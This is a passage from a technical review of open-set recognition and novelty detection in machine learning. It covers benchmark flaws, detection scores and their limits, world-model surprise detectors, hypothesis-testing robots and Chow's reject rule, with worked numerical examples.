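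Improving ordinary accuracy may therefore be the best first step for a team with a weak classifier. But the correlation doesn't mean that an accurate classifier rejects most unknowns, and it may not hold for other tasks. In a later test of seven systems that locate objects in pictures, the system with the best ordinary score had the worst open-set score.

Vaze and colleagues also found that performance depends much more on which classes a tester withholds than on how many. For a classifier trained on cars, a truck is probably harder to reject than a frog. They therefore proposed separate easy and hard tests, graded by how similar the withheld classes are to the training classes.

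### Known classes in the test set

Many benchmarks were flawed because they included "unknown" images that showed known things. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 random images from each of the test sets that researchers commonly used with ImageNet. The table gives some of its results.

| Test set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
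| Vaze and colleagues' easy test | 53.4% |
| Vaze and colleagues' hard test | 41.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap came from the labels. For example, "hayfield" counted as unknown although ImageNet has a class for hay. In other cases a known object appeared in the picture, such as a zebra in a photograph from the "striped" category.

This flaw penalises better classifiers. In one photograph of a flying fox, an animal that ImageNet lacks, a strong model recognised oranges in the background, which are a known class. The benchmark counted this as a failure to reject an unknown. A weaker model labelled the animal a squirrel monkey with low confidence, and the benchmark counted this as a correct rejection. In the Species test set, more than 85% of one strong detector's supposed errors were images that contained a known object.

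Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. They concluded that a clean and difficult test set has to be checked by hand, because software that could do the checking would already have solved the problem.

A second flaw is that unknown images often come from a different source than the known ones, so a detector can tell them apart by style, lighting or framing without detecting that the object is new. To address this, *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) uses 31,807 images in 637 new classes from the same larger collection that ImageNet's known classes come from. The best of eight newer detection methods beat the simple softmax method by 5.5 points of AUROC on an older test set, but by 0.9 points (80.7% to 79.8%) on ImageNet-OOD.

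They then showed that the newer methods were responding to changes in how a known object was pictured. The classifier was almost certain that one photograph showed an ostrich, and all the detectors rated it as more familiar than 99% of the unknown images. After the researchers zoomed in on the ostrich, the classifier was still 98% confident, but two of the newer detectors rated the photograph as more familiar than only about 61% of them. Every method was also more likely to flag a sketch of a known object than a photograph of a new one.

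They also ran the detectors on networks with random weights, a check that is easy to copy. These networks had learned nothing, so the detectors should have scored about 50%, and on the new test set they did. But the detectors consistently flagged blurred pictures as new and accepted noisy ones, so a good score on a test with blurred images may be weak evidence that a detector can recognize new categories. More recent work, such as *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), lists both cleaned sets among its benchmarks.

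### Recent scores

Scores still vary greatly from one task to another. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC among the detection methods in each test.

| Test | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD, average of 13 networks (2023) | 59% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 with CLIP (2025) | 84% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, an older network (2025) | 48% | 65% |
| Rare seizure types (2026) | 55% | 66% |
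| Common seizure types, withheld in turn (2026) | 54% | 58% |

CLIP's results look good on CIFAR-10, where the withheld classes are everyday things. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested CLIP on specialised images, and CLIP did poorly at both classifying known classes and detecting unknown ones. A team with unusual data, such as pictures from a factory, should run its own test.

The seizure results show how much a strict threshold can reduce correct labelling of known types. When the threshold let through only 5% of the recordings of rare types, the best method accepted and correctly labelled just 19% of the recordings of known types. This was partly because the classifier itself was only 55% to 74% accurate on the known types.

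*MOSLD-Bench* (Costache, Dragomir and colleagues, 2026) trained text classifiers on four news or encyclopedia topics in each of 12 languages and then added new topics in three stages. In English, the number of topics rose to 7, 10 and 14, and the accuracy of a fixed classifier was 57%, 40% and 28.5%. If the topics are equally common, a classifier with four labels can score at most 4/7, 4/10 and 4/14, or 57.1%, 40% and 28.6%. The classifier was thus nearly perfect on the four topics it was trained on, and almost all of its errors were on texts about the added topics, which it had no labels for. A system that grouped unfamiliar texts into new topics and retrained itself scored higher, at about 72%, 52% to 58%, and 43%.

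### Vision-language models and their label lists

*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) points out that vision-language models such as CLIP still make a closed-world assumption, even though a user can type in any label. The assumption comes from the user's list of labels, which the paper calls the query set. If "tractor" is not on the list, the model gives a picture of a tractor the closest label that is, however many tractors it saw in training.

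They tested six such classifiers by showing each of ImageNet's 50,000 test images twice, first with all 1,000 labels and then with the correct label removed. Every answer in the second round was therefore wrong. At 95% recall, precision was between 46% and 58%, so about half the accepted answers were wrong.

The test's artificial mix of images explains part of this result. CLIP labelled 31,023 images correctly in the first round and made 50,000 errors in the second, so its precision without a threshold would have been 38%. The threshold raised this only to 46% and still let through about 69% of the errors. Precision would be higher in normal use, where most objects are usually on the list, but a detector that misses this many unknowns is weak whatever the mix.

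Lengthening the list of labels, the obvious remedy, can make the problem worse. When Miller and colleagues added related labels from a large dictionary of concepts, ordinary accuracy and open-set performance both fell, since each new label gives the model another chance to pick the wrong one.

They also tried adding thousands of nonsense words, such as "braxl", and treating an image as unknown if its best match was one of these words. With 2,500 nonsense words, the model ImageBind made 22,872 errors in the second round instead of 50,000, and its precision at 95% recall rose from 53% to 66%. But its ordinary accuracy fell from 76.8% to 68.4%, because some images from known categories also matched nonsense words best.

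Newer models of this type have improved only slowly. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models on 560 descriptions of unusual things, including recent, fictional and culturally specific ones. A model passed on an image if its match score for the correct description exceeded a threshold the researchers had set using 2,000 ordinary pictures. No model passed on as much as 80% of the full set or 60% of a harder subset. The average pass rate on the harder subset was 48% for models from 2022, 51% for those from 2024 and 52% for those from 2025. The researchers chose that subset because an early version of CLIP matched its images poorly, which partly explains the low scores. The test measures recognition, not rejection, but it shows that a model may not recognise a thing even though a user can type in its label.

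Multimodal chat models can name classes outside the list they are given, because they write their answers as text. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports that GPT-4o did so in 5.3% of cases and Qwen3-VL in 10.5%. The usual scoring counts these answers as errors, and an alternative converts each one to the closest listed class. If the picture showed an unlisted tractor, that conversion could change a correct answer to "cat". A tester who wants to find missing categories should keep and read the original answers.

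### "None of the other answers"

The same test works for language models if the tester removes the correct option from a multiple-choice question. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 questions. All six models did worse on these than on the original versions. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell the least, from 93% to 84%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell the most, from 81% to 43%.

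Bedi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models rely on familiar patterns more than on medical reasoning. The models' answers could also reflect an assumption that one of the specific answers must be right, as it usually is in an exam. The results fit either explanation, and 68 questions is a small sample.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, used newer models and a more careful design. They removed the correct option and let the model choose one of the others or abstain. They prompted it to abstain if no option was valid and explained that a correct answer earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1, and abstaining scored 0. To rule out ignorance, they also separately analyzed the questions each model had answered correctly every time in their original form.

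| Model and subject | Chose a wrong option | Same, on questions it had reliably solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, mathematics | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5, mathematics | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, mathematics | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, mathematics | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, mixed subjects | 46.5% | 42.2% |

The two columns are close, so most of these errors did not come from a lack of knowledge. The models could solve the problem when the correct answer was listed, but sometimes picked a wrong option when it was missing.

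Deliberate guessing doesn't explain the errors well either. With these points, a guess is worthwhile on average if it has more than a 20% chance of being right. Kim and Jung also tried penalties of 0.5 and 2 points, which change that threshold to 11% and 33%, and the error rates hardly changed. The wording of the prompt made much more difference. When the prompt mentioned the penalty but not the possibility that every option was wrong, Gemini 3.0 Flash's error rate on reliably solved questions was 31% instead of 9%, and GPT-5-mini's was 24% instead of 13%. Designers who give a model a list should therefore tell it that the list may not contain the answer.

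A model that always abstained would get a perfect score on this test. Paired tests with all-or-nothing scoring, such as *AgentAbstain*, prevent this. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024) introduced a version for questions about pictures, called absent answer detection. *Dr. No* (2026) reports results scored in pairs.

Testers also need to check that the wording doesn't give the answer away. *MMOOC* (2026) tests whether multimodal models refuse questions that a picture can't settle. When the researchers left out the picture, Qwen3-VL-30B still scored 58% for refusing, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4%. Some models may have reacted to cues in the questions or refused too readily, so a high score on the full test does not show that they examined the picture.

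Language models also become less accurate when given longer lists, even when the right answer is on them. When Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) increased the number of options from 5 to 160 in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, accuracy fell in every task they tried. As the lists grew, the models gave the correct answer less probability and increasingly favoured options near the start. With 160 options, splitting the list into small groups and comparing the winners raised one small model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. This should help a designer who needs a long list, but it doesn't help when the right answer is missing from the list.

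### Intrusion detection

Network security had the same problem earlier. Researchers had spent years building systems that learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag everything else as a possible attack, but few organisations used them. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike them. A spam filter works well because it learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail. These intrusion detectors have examples only of normal traffic. Flagging the rest makes sense only if the examples cover everything normal, and ordinary traffic is far too varied for that.

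False alarms make this worse, because an analyst has to investigate each one. In the example with 2,000 known images and 20 unknown ones, the detector rejects 100 known images and 8 unknown ones, so 93% of its alarms are false. Attacks are usually much rarer than one event in a hundred, so the share of false alarms would be even higher. Sommer and Paxson recommended looking for a narrow, well-defined kind of attack, testing on real traffic, and examining what a detector responds to.

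Later reviews suggest that researchers did not fully follow this advice. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Daniel Arp and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three common pitfalls in each, such as unrepresentative data or testing only in a laboratory.

Some recent results are better, at least on a narrow task. *CAPTA* (2026) describes a method that lets an online service identify which language model is behind an AI agent. When the researchers withheld 5 of their 25 models at random and set a threshold meant to reject 5% of known cases, the method detected 89.9% of the unknown models and identified the 20 known ones with 94.7% accuracy. Withholding models at random does not test how well the method handles an attacker who disguises an agent as a known model, which would be a harder case.

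### Categories the tester already knows

The main objection to all these tests is that the tester can withhold only categories that somebody has already thought of. A system that rejects trucks may still accept something nobody had imagined. Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge this limit in describing how they built NINCO. Because there is no way to draw a random sample from all the concepts that might turn up in use, an average over withheld classes does not estimate how the system will do on real unknowns.

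Although the tester knows the withheld category, it is as new to the system as one that nobody has thought of, provided that it was also absent from any earlier training. The test can therefore show how the system responds to a category that differs from the known ones by a certain amount. Testers should withhold many categories in turn, some very similar to the known ones and some very different, and report the worst results as well as the average.

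The seizure study gives a rough check on this reply. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues withheld each of the four common seizure types in turn, and also tested four types that were too rare to train on. Averaged over all methods, the AUROC was 57% for the withheld types and 62% for the rare ones, so the withheld types were slightly harder to detect, though the reverse was true in one of the four rounds. The rare types also came only from patients who were new to the system, so the system may have partly detected new patients instead of new seizure types.

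A tester can also withhold categories by date. The team behind the release agent could train a detector on the first half of its log and test it on reasons that first appeared in the second half. Those reasons are probably more like the new ones still to come than any the team would have picked itself. If the detector misses 60% of them, and the missing mass is still 0.3%, about 180 of the next 100,000 requests will have a new reason that it fails to flag.

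The same idea works for an agent's instructions. The team could delete one of the five relations from the glossary, such as deployment approval, along with the rule that uses it, then give the agent requests in which a missing approval is the only problem and see whether it notices that something is wrong. This only works if the request or the agent's tools contain some trace of the problem, such as a comment from a manager who has not signed off. If a release freeze appears only in a security team calendar that the agent can't see, the agent's inputs will be the same with or without the freeze, so no detector that relies on those inputs can detect it.

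## Detecting novelty while the system runs

A novelty detector can raise an alarm while the system runs if the agent's inputs contain some trace of a new category. Most detectors reduce each input to a single score and raise an alarm if the score is too low. A designer can add such a detector to a finished system without guessing what the new category will be. However, some ordinary inputs get low scores and some new ones get high scores, and how often this happens depends on what the score measures.

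### Three scores

The usual scores for image classifiers use only numbers that the network already computes. *BootOOD* (2025) attributes their wide use to this simplicity. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability:

s(x) = max(p₁, …, p_K)

In the tractor example, the highest probability was 96.5%, so a detector using this score would accept the tractor as a cat.

The energy score uses the logits before the softmax discards their overall level:

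s(x) = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The tractor's logits of -5, -9 and -9 give an energy score of -4.96. A cat with logits of 5, 1 and 1 has the same softmax probability as the tractor but an energy score of 5.04, so a threshold of zero would separate them. But standard training doesn't require familiar images to have high logits, so the energy score works only to the extent that training happens to produce this pattern.

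The Mahalanobis score uses features, the numbers that a network computes just before the logits:

s(x) = -min_c (e(x) - μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) - μ_c)

Here e(x) is the list of features for the input, μ_c is the average list for class c in the training data, and Σ describes how much the features vary around those averages. The score is low if the input is far from every known class, relative to the normal variation. Suppose a network has two independent features, with variances of 4 and 0.25. If a picture differs from the average cat by 2 on the first feature only, its squared distance is 2²/4 = 1, which is unremarkable. The same difference on the second feature alone gives 2²/0.25 = 16, because cats hardly vary on that feature.

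### Doubt and distance are not novelty

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that none of these scores measures whether an input is new. Logit-based scores measure uncertainty about which known label to give, and feature-based scores measure distance from the training examples. A classifier can confidently give a known label to a new object whose features resemble those of the training examples.

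In one experiment, a small network learned to tell photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy and was then tested on dogs. Telling those three classes apart did not require features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

Such an overlap limits every detector that uses the same features. To estimate the limit for networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, an advantage no real detector has. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups in the harder tests. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, though a more flexible classifier might reduce it somewhat.

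Features that have nothing to do with the new category also make detection worse. Keeping only the combinations of features that best separated known images from unknown ones raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one set of unknowns made detection worse for two others, so a designer can't choose the right features without knowing which unknowns will appear.

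Logit-based scores can also be low for familiar inputs. A photograph that contains several known objects leaves a classifier unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues used the scores to separate such photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 60%. Classifiers also often accepted unknown inputs as known. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of known images also accepted more than 60% of unknown ones on average. A language model trained to judge how two sentences relate wrongly accepted about 92% of the examples from a question-answering dataset.

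Their "striped" example is weaker than it looks. All the logit-based scores did about as badly as guessing on that category, but Bitterwolf and colleagues had found a zebra in it. ImageNet has a label for zebras, so accepting that image as known is correct. The result for dogs does not have this problem, since the network had no label for them.

### Larger models, outlier training and other remedies

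Li and colleagues tested the usual remedies and found that each helps in some cases without solving the problem:

- Larger networks trained on more data detected new categories better, but they improved slowly. Even the largest, which had learned from internet-scale data, left more than 5% of what the researchers call irreducible error.
- In outlier training, the designer adds unrelated images and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known labels when it sees them. This improved detection in most tests with new categories, but not with handwritten digits, which looked very different from the outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of known objects.
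- An extra "unseen" class worked only for things similar to its training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unseen class. It rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
- Bayesian methods estimate how unsure a network is about its own parameters. As the amount of training data grew, this uncertainty shrank and detection got worse, although new categories were no less likely to turn up.

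Another approach is to estimate how probable each input is under the training distribution and flag the improbable ones. This also fails to measure novelty, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. Suppose known inputs are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and new inputs from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known inputs assigns -2 and 2 the same probability density, so an ordinary -2 is as likely to be flagged as a 2, and the AUROC is 85.5%. A model that wrongly places the mean at some very low number flags only high values, and its AUROC is 92.1%. The worse model is the better detector because the new inputs happen to be higher than the known ones, but nobody could choose a helpful error without knowing where the new inputs lie.

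Li and colleagues conclude that small changes to the scores will not fix this. They recommend developing methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Such an estimate requires an assumption about the other distribution, which is hard to justify for a category nobody has thought of.

### When detection cannot be learned

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which builds on a 2022 paper, study when a detector that trains only on known data will approach the best possible performance as that data grows. They prove that this requires a single classifier that can both label known inputs and reject new ones, and do each as well as a classifier that only had that one job. If a share α of the inputs is new, the condition is

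min R(h) = (1 - α) · min R_known(h) + α · min R_new(h)

R is the error rate on all inputs, R_known and R_new are the error rates on each kind, and each minimum runs over all available classifiers h.

The condition can fail when known and new inputs overlap. Suppose a detector must use weight alone to distinguish the earlier horses, which weigh 400 to 600 kg, from a new category, cows that weigh 500 to 700 kg. Weights are spread evenly within each range, and half the animals are cows. The right-hand side is zero, because a rule that accepts everything makes no errors on horses and a rule that rejects everything makes none on cows. But any single rule gets at least a quarter of the animals wrong, because weight doesn't distinguish horses from cows between 500 and 600 kg. More training data on horses would not lower that minimum.

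*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and new inputs don't overlap. Intuitively, the training data is the same whatever the new inputs are, so a boundary that suits one kind of new input may be wrong for another.

These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible kind of new input, but they don't show that detectors are useless. Fang and colleagues note that some of the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice, and they give theoretical support for several existing methods. *A Closer Look* provides an algorithm for each case it finds learnable.

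The choice of detector also matters. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 versions of the same network, each trained differently. Many detectors that worked with standard training did worse with other training methods, so a team should retest its detector whenever it retrains the classifier. Detectors that used more of the network's internal features held up better. The more accurate versions of the network did not reliably detect new inputs better, which weakens the case for improving ordinary accuracy first that Vaze and colleagues' results had supported.

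Li and colleagues argue convincingly that a high score does not prove an input is familiar. But a detector that catches 40% of new categories may still be useful if its alarms are easy to check.

### Surprise in world models

A world model has an advantage over a classifier in detecting novelty because its predictions can be checked against the next observation. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) uses this check to detect sudden, permanent changes in an environment, such as lava appearing in a maze.

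They worked mainly with DreamerV2, a world model that plays games from images. At each step, it combines its history with the current image to estimate the state of the game. The researchers also have it estimate the state from less information, and measure how far each of these estimates is from the full one. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence for this, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The detector raises an alarm if

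D_history > D_nothing - D_image

D_history is the divergence for the estimate made from only the history, D_image is for the estimate made from only the current image, and D_nothing is for the estimate made from neither.

In a familiar game, the history already predicts the current state well, so D_history is small. The image is also much more useful than no information, so the right-hand side is large. With invented numbers, D_history might be 0.5, D_nothing 8 and D_image 2. Since 0.5 is less than 8 - 2 = 6, the detector raises no alarm. When lava appears, the history no longer predicts the state, so D_history might jump to 7. The image alone also becomes less useful to the model, so D_image might rise to 5. Now 7 is greater than 8 - 5 = 3, and the detector raises an alarm.

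This test needs no threshold set by hand. Zollicoffer and colleagues consider this essential, because choosing a threshold requires some idea of how large the change will be.

In unchanged environments, the false alarm rate was at most 1%. An earlier method, RIQN, had rates between 17% and 43% in four Atari games. Even at 1%, a detector that checks every step would raise about ten false alarms in 1,000 steps.

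The delay before a correct alarm varied much more. The table gives a few results, with the delay counted from the first step when the change was visible.

| Environment and change | Average delay in steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars become invisible | 0.01 or less | 99% or more |
| Kangaroo, floors swapped | 9.9 | 79% |
| Seaquest, gravity added | 45.8 | 95% |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 52.6 | 71% |
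| Four-legged robot, stronger damping | 112.9 | 51% |

The detector was fastest when the change was obvious in the image. Stronger damping changes how the robot moves more than how it looks, and the AUROC of 51% means the score hardly responded to it. The eventual alarm may have come by chance. At 20 steps a second, a delay of 112.9 steps lasts 5.6 seconds, the same as the time between the Uber car first labelling the woman and hitting her.

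The detector also flagged ordinary things that the agent had never looked at. In one maze, the agent always learned to walk from left to right through a door, so it never saw the back of the door. The researchers then disabled the goal and tested whether the detector would flag the agent's contact with it. The detector's first flag was most often for the view back through the door, and its accuracy was 49%. When they trained the agent from both sides of the maze, accuracy rose to 91%. The score can't distinguish a change in the maze from a part of the maze that is new only to the model.

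The detector can also miss a change because it compares the model's internal estimates instead of the images themselves. If the encoder reconstructs new scenes as familiar ones, as Hansen and Wang's tokenizer did, those estimates may not reflect the change.

### More recent detectors for world models

Several 2026 papers combine detection with some kind of repair. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a robot tracks its world model's errors in predicting observations and rewards. It treats an error more than three standard deviations from the recent average as a sign of change. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, about 0.27% of them would cross this limit without any change. A gradual change might never trigger detection, because the recent average would rise along with the errors.

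*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) also detects abrupt changes from prediction error. The system then discards outdated training examples but keeps its learned representation of the scene. This makes sense if the controls or the physics have changed and the objects have not. It would be less useful if a new kind of object appears that the old representation can't express.

*How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) leaves the world model unchanged and estimates how the effect of the robot's actions has shifted, with a guarantee on the rate of false alarms. It searches for a transformation of the action inputs that would explain the observations. This gives a more specific diagnosis than "something is new", but it assumes the change takes a particular form. A new obstacle isn't a change in the robot's controls, so the method might miss it or explain it wrongly.

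A robot that waits for a contradiction has also already acted by the time it finds one. *MEND* (2026) instead looks for errors in predicted futures, which seem plausible until the real outcome is observed. It detects a bad prediction, locates the wrong parts and corrects them. This is feasible partly because a small part of each prediction contains a disproportionate share of the error.

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, use a novelty score to choose between plans before the robot moves. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the states in the training data, so a large reconstruction error suggests that a predicted state is unfamiliar. The planner minimises

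cost = distance from the goal + w × (sum of reconstruction errors along the way)

With a suitable weight w, simulated robots ended closer to their goals. The remaining distance fell by 7% in the particle-pushing task, 27% in the rope task and 42% in the cloth task. These figures come from five scenes per task and use the best of four weights for each. With a poorly chosen weight, the robots did worse on the particle task than they did without the novelty score.

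Jing and Boularias acknowledge that their planner is biased against unseen states. That bias is sensible if a familiar route exists, but a robot may have to enter an unfamiliar state to finish its task or to learn that the state is harmless.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if new categories are rare. Suppose that 0.3% of the release agent's requests involve a new category, as in the earlier estimate. A detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The probability that an alarm is correct is then

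P(new | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.003) / (0.95 × 0.003 + 0.05 × 0.997) = 5.4%

Out of 100,000 requests, 300 are new and the detector catches 285 of them. But it also flags 4,985 of the 99,700 ordinary requests. If a person needs two minutes to check each alarm, checking all 5,270 takes about 176 hours.

Lowering the false alarm rate helps more than catching the last few new cases. In the table, the share of new requests stays at 0.3% while the detector varies.

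| New cases caught | False alarm rate | Alarms per 100,000 requests | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 5,270 | 5.4% |
| 100% | 5% | 5,285 | 5.7% |
| 40% | 5% | 5,105 | 2.4% |
| 95% | 1% | 1,282 | 22% |
| 95% | 0.29% | 574 | 50% |

The third row is slightly better than the average result for logit-based scores in Li and colleagues' tests. A detector that catches 95% of new cases needs a false alarm rate of about 0.29% for half of its alarms to be correct.

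A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. A detector that raises an alarm only when both checks flag a request then catches 0.95² ≈ 90% of new cases and wrongly flags 0.05² = 0.25% of the rest, so about 52% of its alarms are correct. But checks that use the same features tend to make the same mistakes. For example, looking at the back of the door twice would probably produce two false alarms. A second check would be more useful if it drew on different information, such as the security team's calendar instead of the text of the request.

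The consequences of errors also matter. Eighteen false alarms for every correct one may be acceptable if a missed case could expose customers' passwords, but probably not for a cleaning robot that meets an unfamiliar chair.

### Testing a guess about a household

After an alarm, a system can try to find out what is missing and add it to its model. The household robot of Xiao and colleagues does something similar when a task requires knowledge that it lacks. Their method, called HUME, has four steps:

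1. A language model translates the instruction into a formal goal and compares it with what the robot knows. For "serve a heated chicken burger", the robot may lack a burger, a way to tell which burger is chicken, and an action that heats it.
2. The language model proposes a hypothesis for each gap, along with a way to test it. For example, there may be a plate in the fridge, which the robot can check by standing in front of the open fridge.
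3. A planner looks for actions that both test the hypotheses and reach the goal. Actions that rely on an untested hypothesis cost ten times as much, so the planner prefers to test first.
4. The robot carries out the plan. If a test confirms the hypothesis, the robot adds it to its model. Otherwise it records the failure, and the language model proposes something else.

In one demonstration, a robot had to set a microwave to defrost for 40 seconds without knowing how much time the "+" button added. It guessed ten seconds, pressed the button and saw the display rise by five. It corrected its model, made a new plan and set the right time. In another, a robot pressed a switch to turn off the living room light, went to check and found the light still on, so it returned and tried the other switch.

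Robots that tested their guesses succeeded more often than robots that treated them as facts, both in simulated homes with an average of 52 objects and 34 locations and in a block-stacking task. Planners that could not add anything to their model consistently failed the block-stacking task. A real robot also succeeded more often when it tested its guesses, on five tasks with three trials each. The researchers repeated failed movements and reset the scene when the robot dropped something, so these trials tested the planning more than the whole robot.

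A test can also confirm something false. In one failure, the robot picked up a fish burger and the vision-language model identified it as chicken. The robot's grip can affect the result, because its hand can hide the packaging or the red button on a remote control.

HUME can add a word to the robot's vocabulary only if the instruction contains it. The request includes the word "chicken", so the robot can look for that property. But someone who asks for a tray usually won't mention the glass standing on it. If the robot's model has no term for one object standing on another, comparing the goal with the model reveals no gap, and HUME generates no hypothesis.

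The method also assumes that the task is possible, that the language model finds the right hypothesis within a limited number of attempts, and that the robot's basic skills work. The planner considers only the outcome in which each hypothesis is true. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a robot that goes through an unknown door to test a hypothesis but then can't open it from the other side.

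### Finding a distinction that nobody named

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system that doesn't need an instruction that names what is missing, and tests it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A language model writes a program that predicts the result of each action, and keeps separate notes on ideas still too uncertain to program.

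The system has two ways to detect a gap. The first is a wrong prediction, which stops the current plan. The language model then revises the program until it matches every recorded move.

The second uses a table of what happened each time the player took the same action with the same kind of object in the same circumstances. The games involve no chance, so different results mean the system is missing some relevant difference between the cases. This can reveal a gap in the vocabulary before anyone has a name for what is missing.

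Suppose the player has tried to move right ten times. It moved six times and stayed put four times. The system estimates the probability of each effect e and the overall uncertainty η as

q(e) = (1 + n_e) / (m + n)

η = -Σ q(e) log q(e) / log m

Here n_e is the number of times the effect occurred, n is the number of attempts, and m is the number of possible effects. With two effects, the probabilities are 7/12 and 5/12, and η is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

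The language model might now propose a new property, "there is a wall to the right". If the six successful moves all had open space to the right and the four failures all had a wall, the uncertainties of the two groups are 0.54 and 0.65. Their weighted average is 0.59, well below 0.98, so the system keeps the property. Further consistent moves would bring the uncertainty closer to zero. The system would reject a property that didn't separate the results, because it would not reduce the uncertainty enough.

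The system also uses the table to decide what to try next. It favours actions that it has rarely tested or that have had mixed results, because repeating familiar actions may never reveal the missing rule.

OPINE-World raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 1.5% to 78.4% and GPT-5.5's from 0.5% to 84.3%. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number humans need. With OPINE-World, Claude completed 20 of the 25 games and GPT-5.5 completed 21. A rival system built on GPT-5.5 scored 63.7%, so part of the improvement probably comes from giving the model any well-designed system for learning and planning.

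The table of effects accounted for a substantial part of the gain. Without it, the Claude version scored 58.2% and completed 12 games. Courtis and colleagues examined nine games in which removing the table changed how many levels the system completed. The full system discovered 920 different effects and the reduced one 449. Both turned nearly all the effects they had seen into rules, so the reduced system did worse mainly because it found less evidence. In a shorter comparison with 400 actions per game, random exploration scored 39%, against 66% for the full system and 53% for the system without the table.

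The method depends heavily on the games being deterministic. In a world with chance events, the same action can have different results even if the model is complete, so the system might keep looking for a missing property that does not exist. Courtis and colleagues accept that a model that agrees with past moves may still be wrong about situations the player has not visited. In a separate test on one game, programs learned from a fixed record of 757 actions predicted 84% of unseen results exactly. Some explorations wasted actions on uncertainties unrelated to the goal.

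Exploration is also much safer in a game than in a company. A player who tries an unknown button usually risks only losing a level, but an agent that deletes a customer's database to see what happens can't start again. The method also takes a lot of compute, since a single game could use up to two billion tokens.

A team could still use the idea without letting an agent experiment. Suppose the release agent has approved 50 releases with identical entries for all five relations in its glossary. Of these, 47 went ahead and the security team reversed three. The five relations can't explain the difference, so someone should read the three reversed cases. All three may have happened during a freeze, or they may have nothing in common. If a freeze explains them, the team has found a category missing from its glossary, but only after the agent approved three releases it should have stopped.

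## Abstaining, asking or stopping

An agent that abstains in time can avoid harm even if nobody has identified the missing category. It can reject the input, ask for information or stop. Each option has drawbacks, so the designer needs a rule for when the agent should abstain, but the usual rule relies on probabilities that leave out the missing category.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a rejection costs d and a correct answer costs nothing. If the most likely class has probability p, answering costs 1 - p on average, so the system should reject the input when 1 - p is greater than d:

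reject if max(p₁, …, p_K) < 1 - d

Under Chow's rule, from *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a system answers only if its highest probability is at least 1 − d. If d is 0.1, the system needs a probability of at least 90%. The softmax in the earlier example gave the tractor a 96.5% chance of being a cat, so the system answers "cat". To make the system reject the tractor, the designer would have to set d below 0.035, and the system would then also reject many real cats.

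*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits Chow with showing that the rule is optimal if the designer knows the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the estimated probabilities make the rule suboptimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds can help if a classifier is overconfident about cats, but the designer needs examples of the classifier's mistakes to set them, and has no examples from a missing category.

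Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate without labelled test cases, from how often the system rejects inputs at different thresholds. For 100 tractors scored at 96.5%, the method gives 3.5 errors, but all 100 answers are wrong.

### Risk and coverage

Researchers call a classifier that may decline to answer a selective classifier. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) gives the usual definitions of the two numbers that describe it:

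coverage = P(the system answers)

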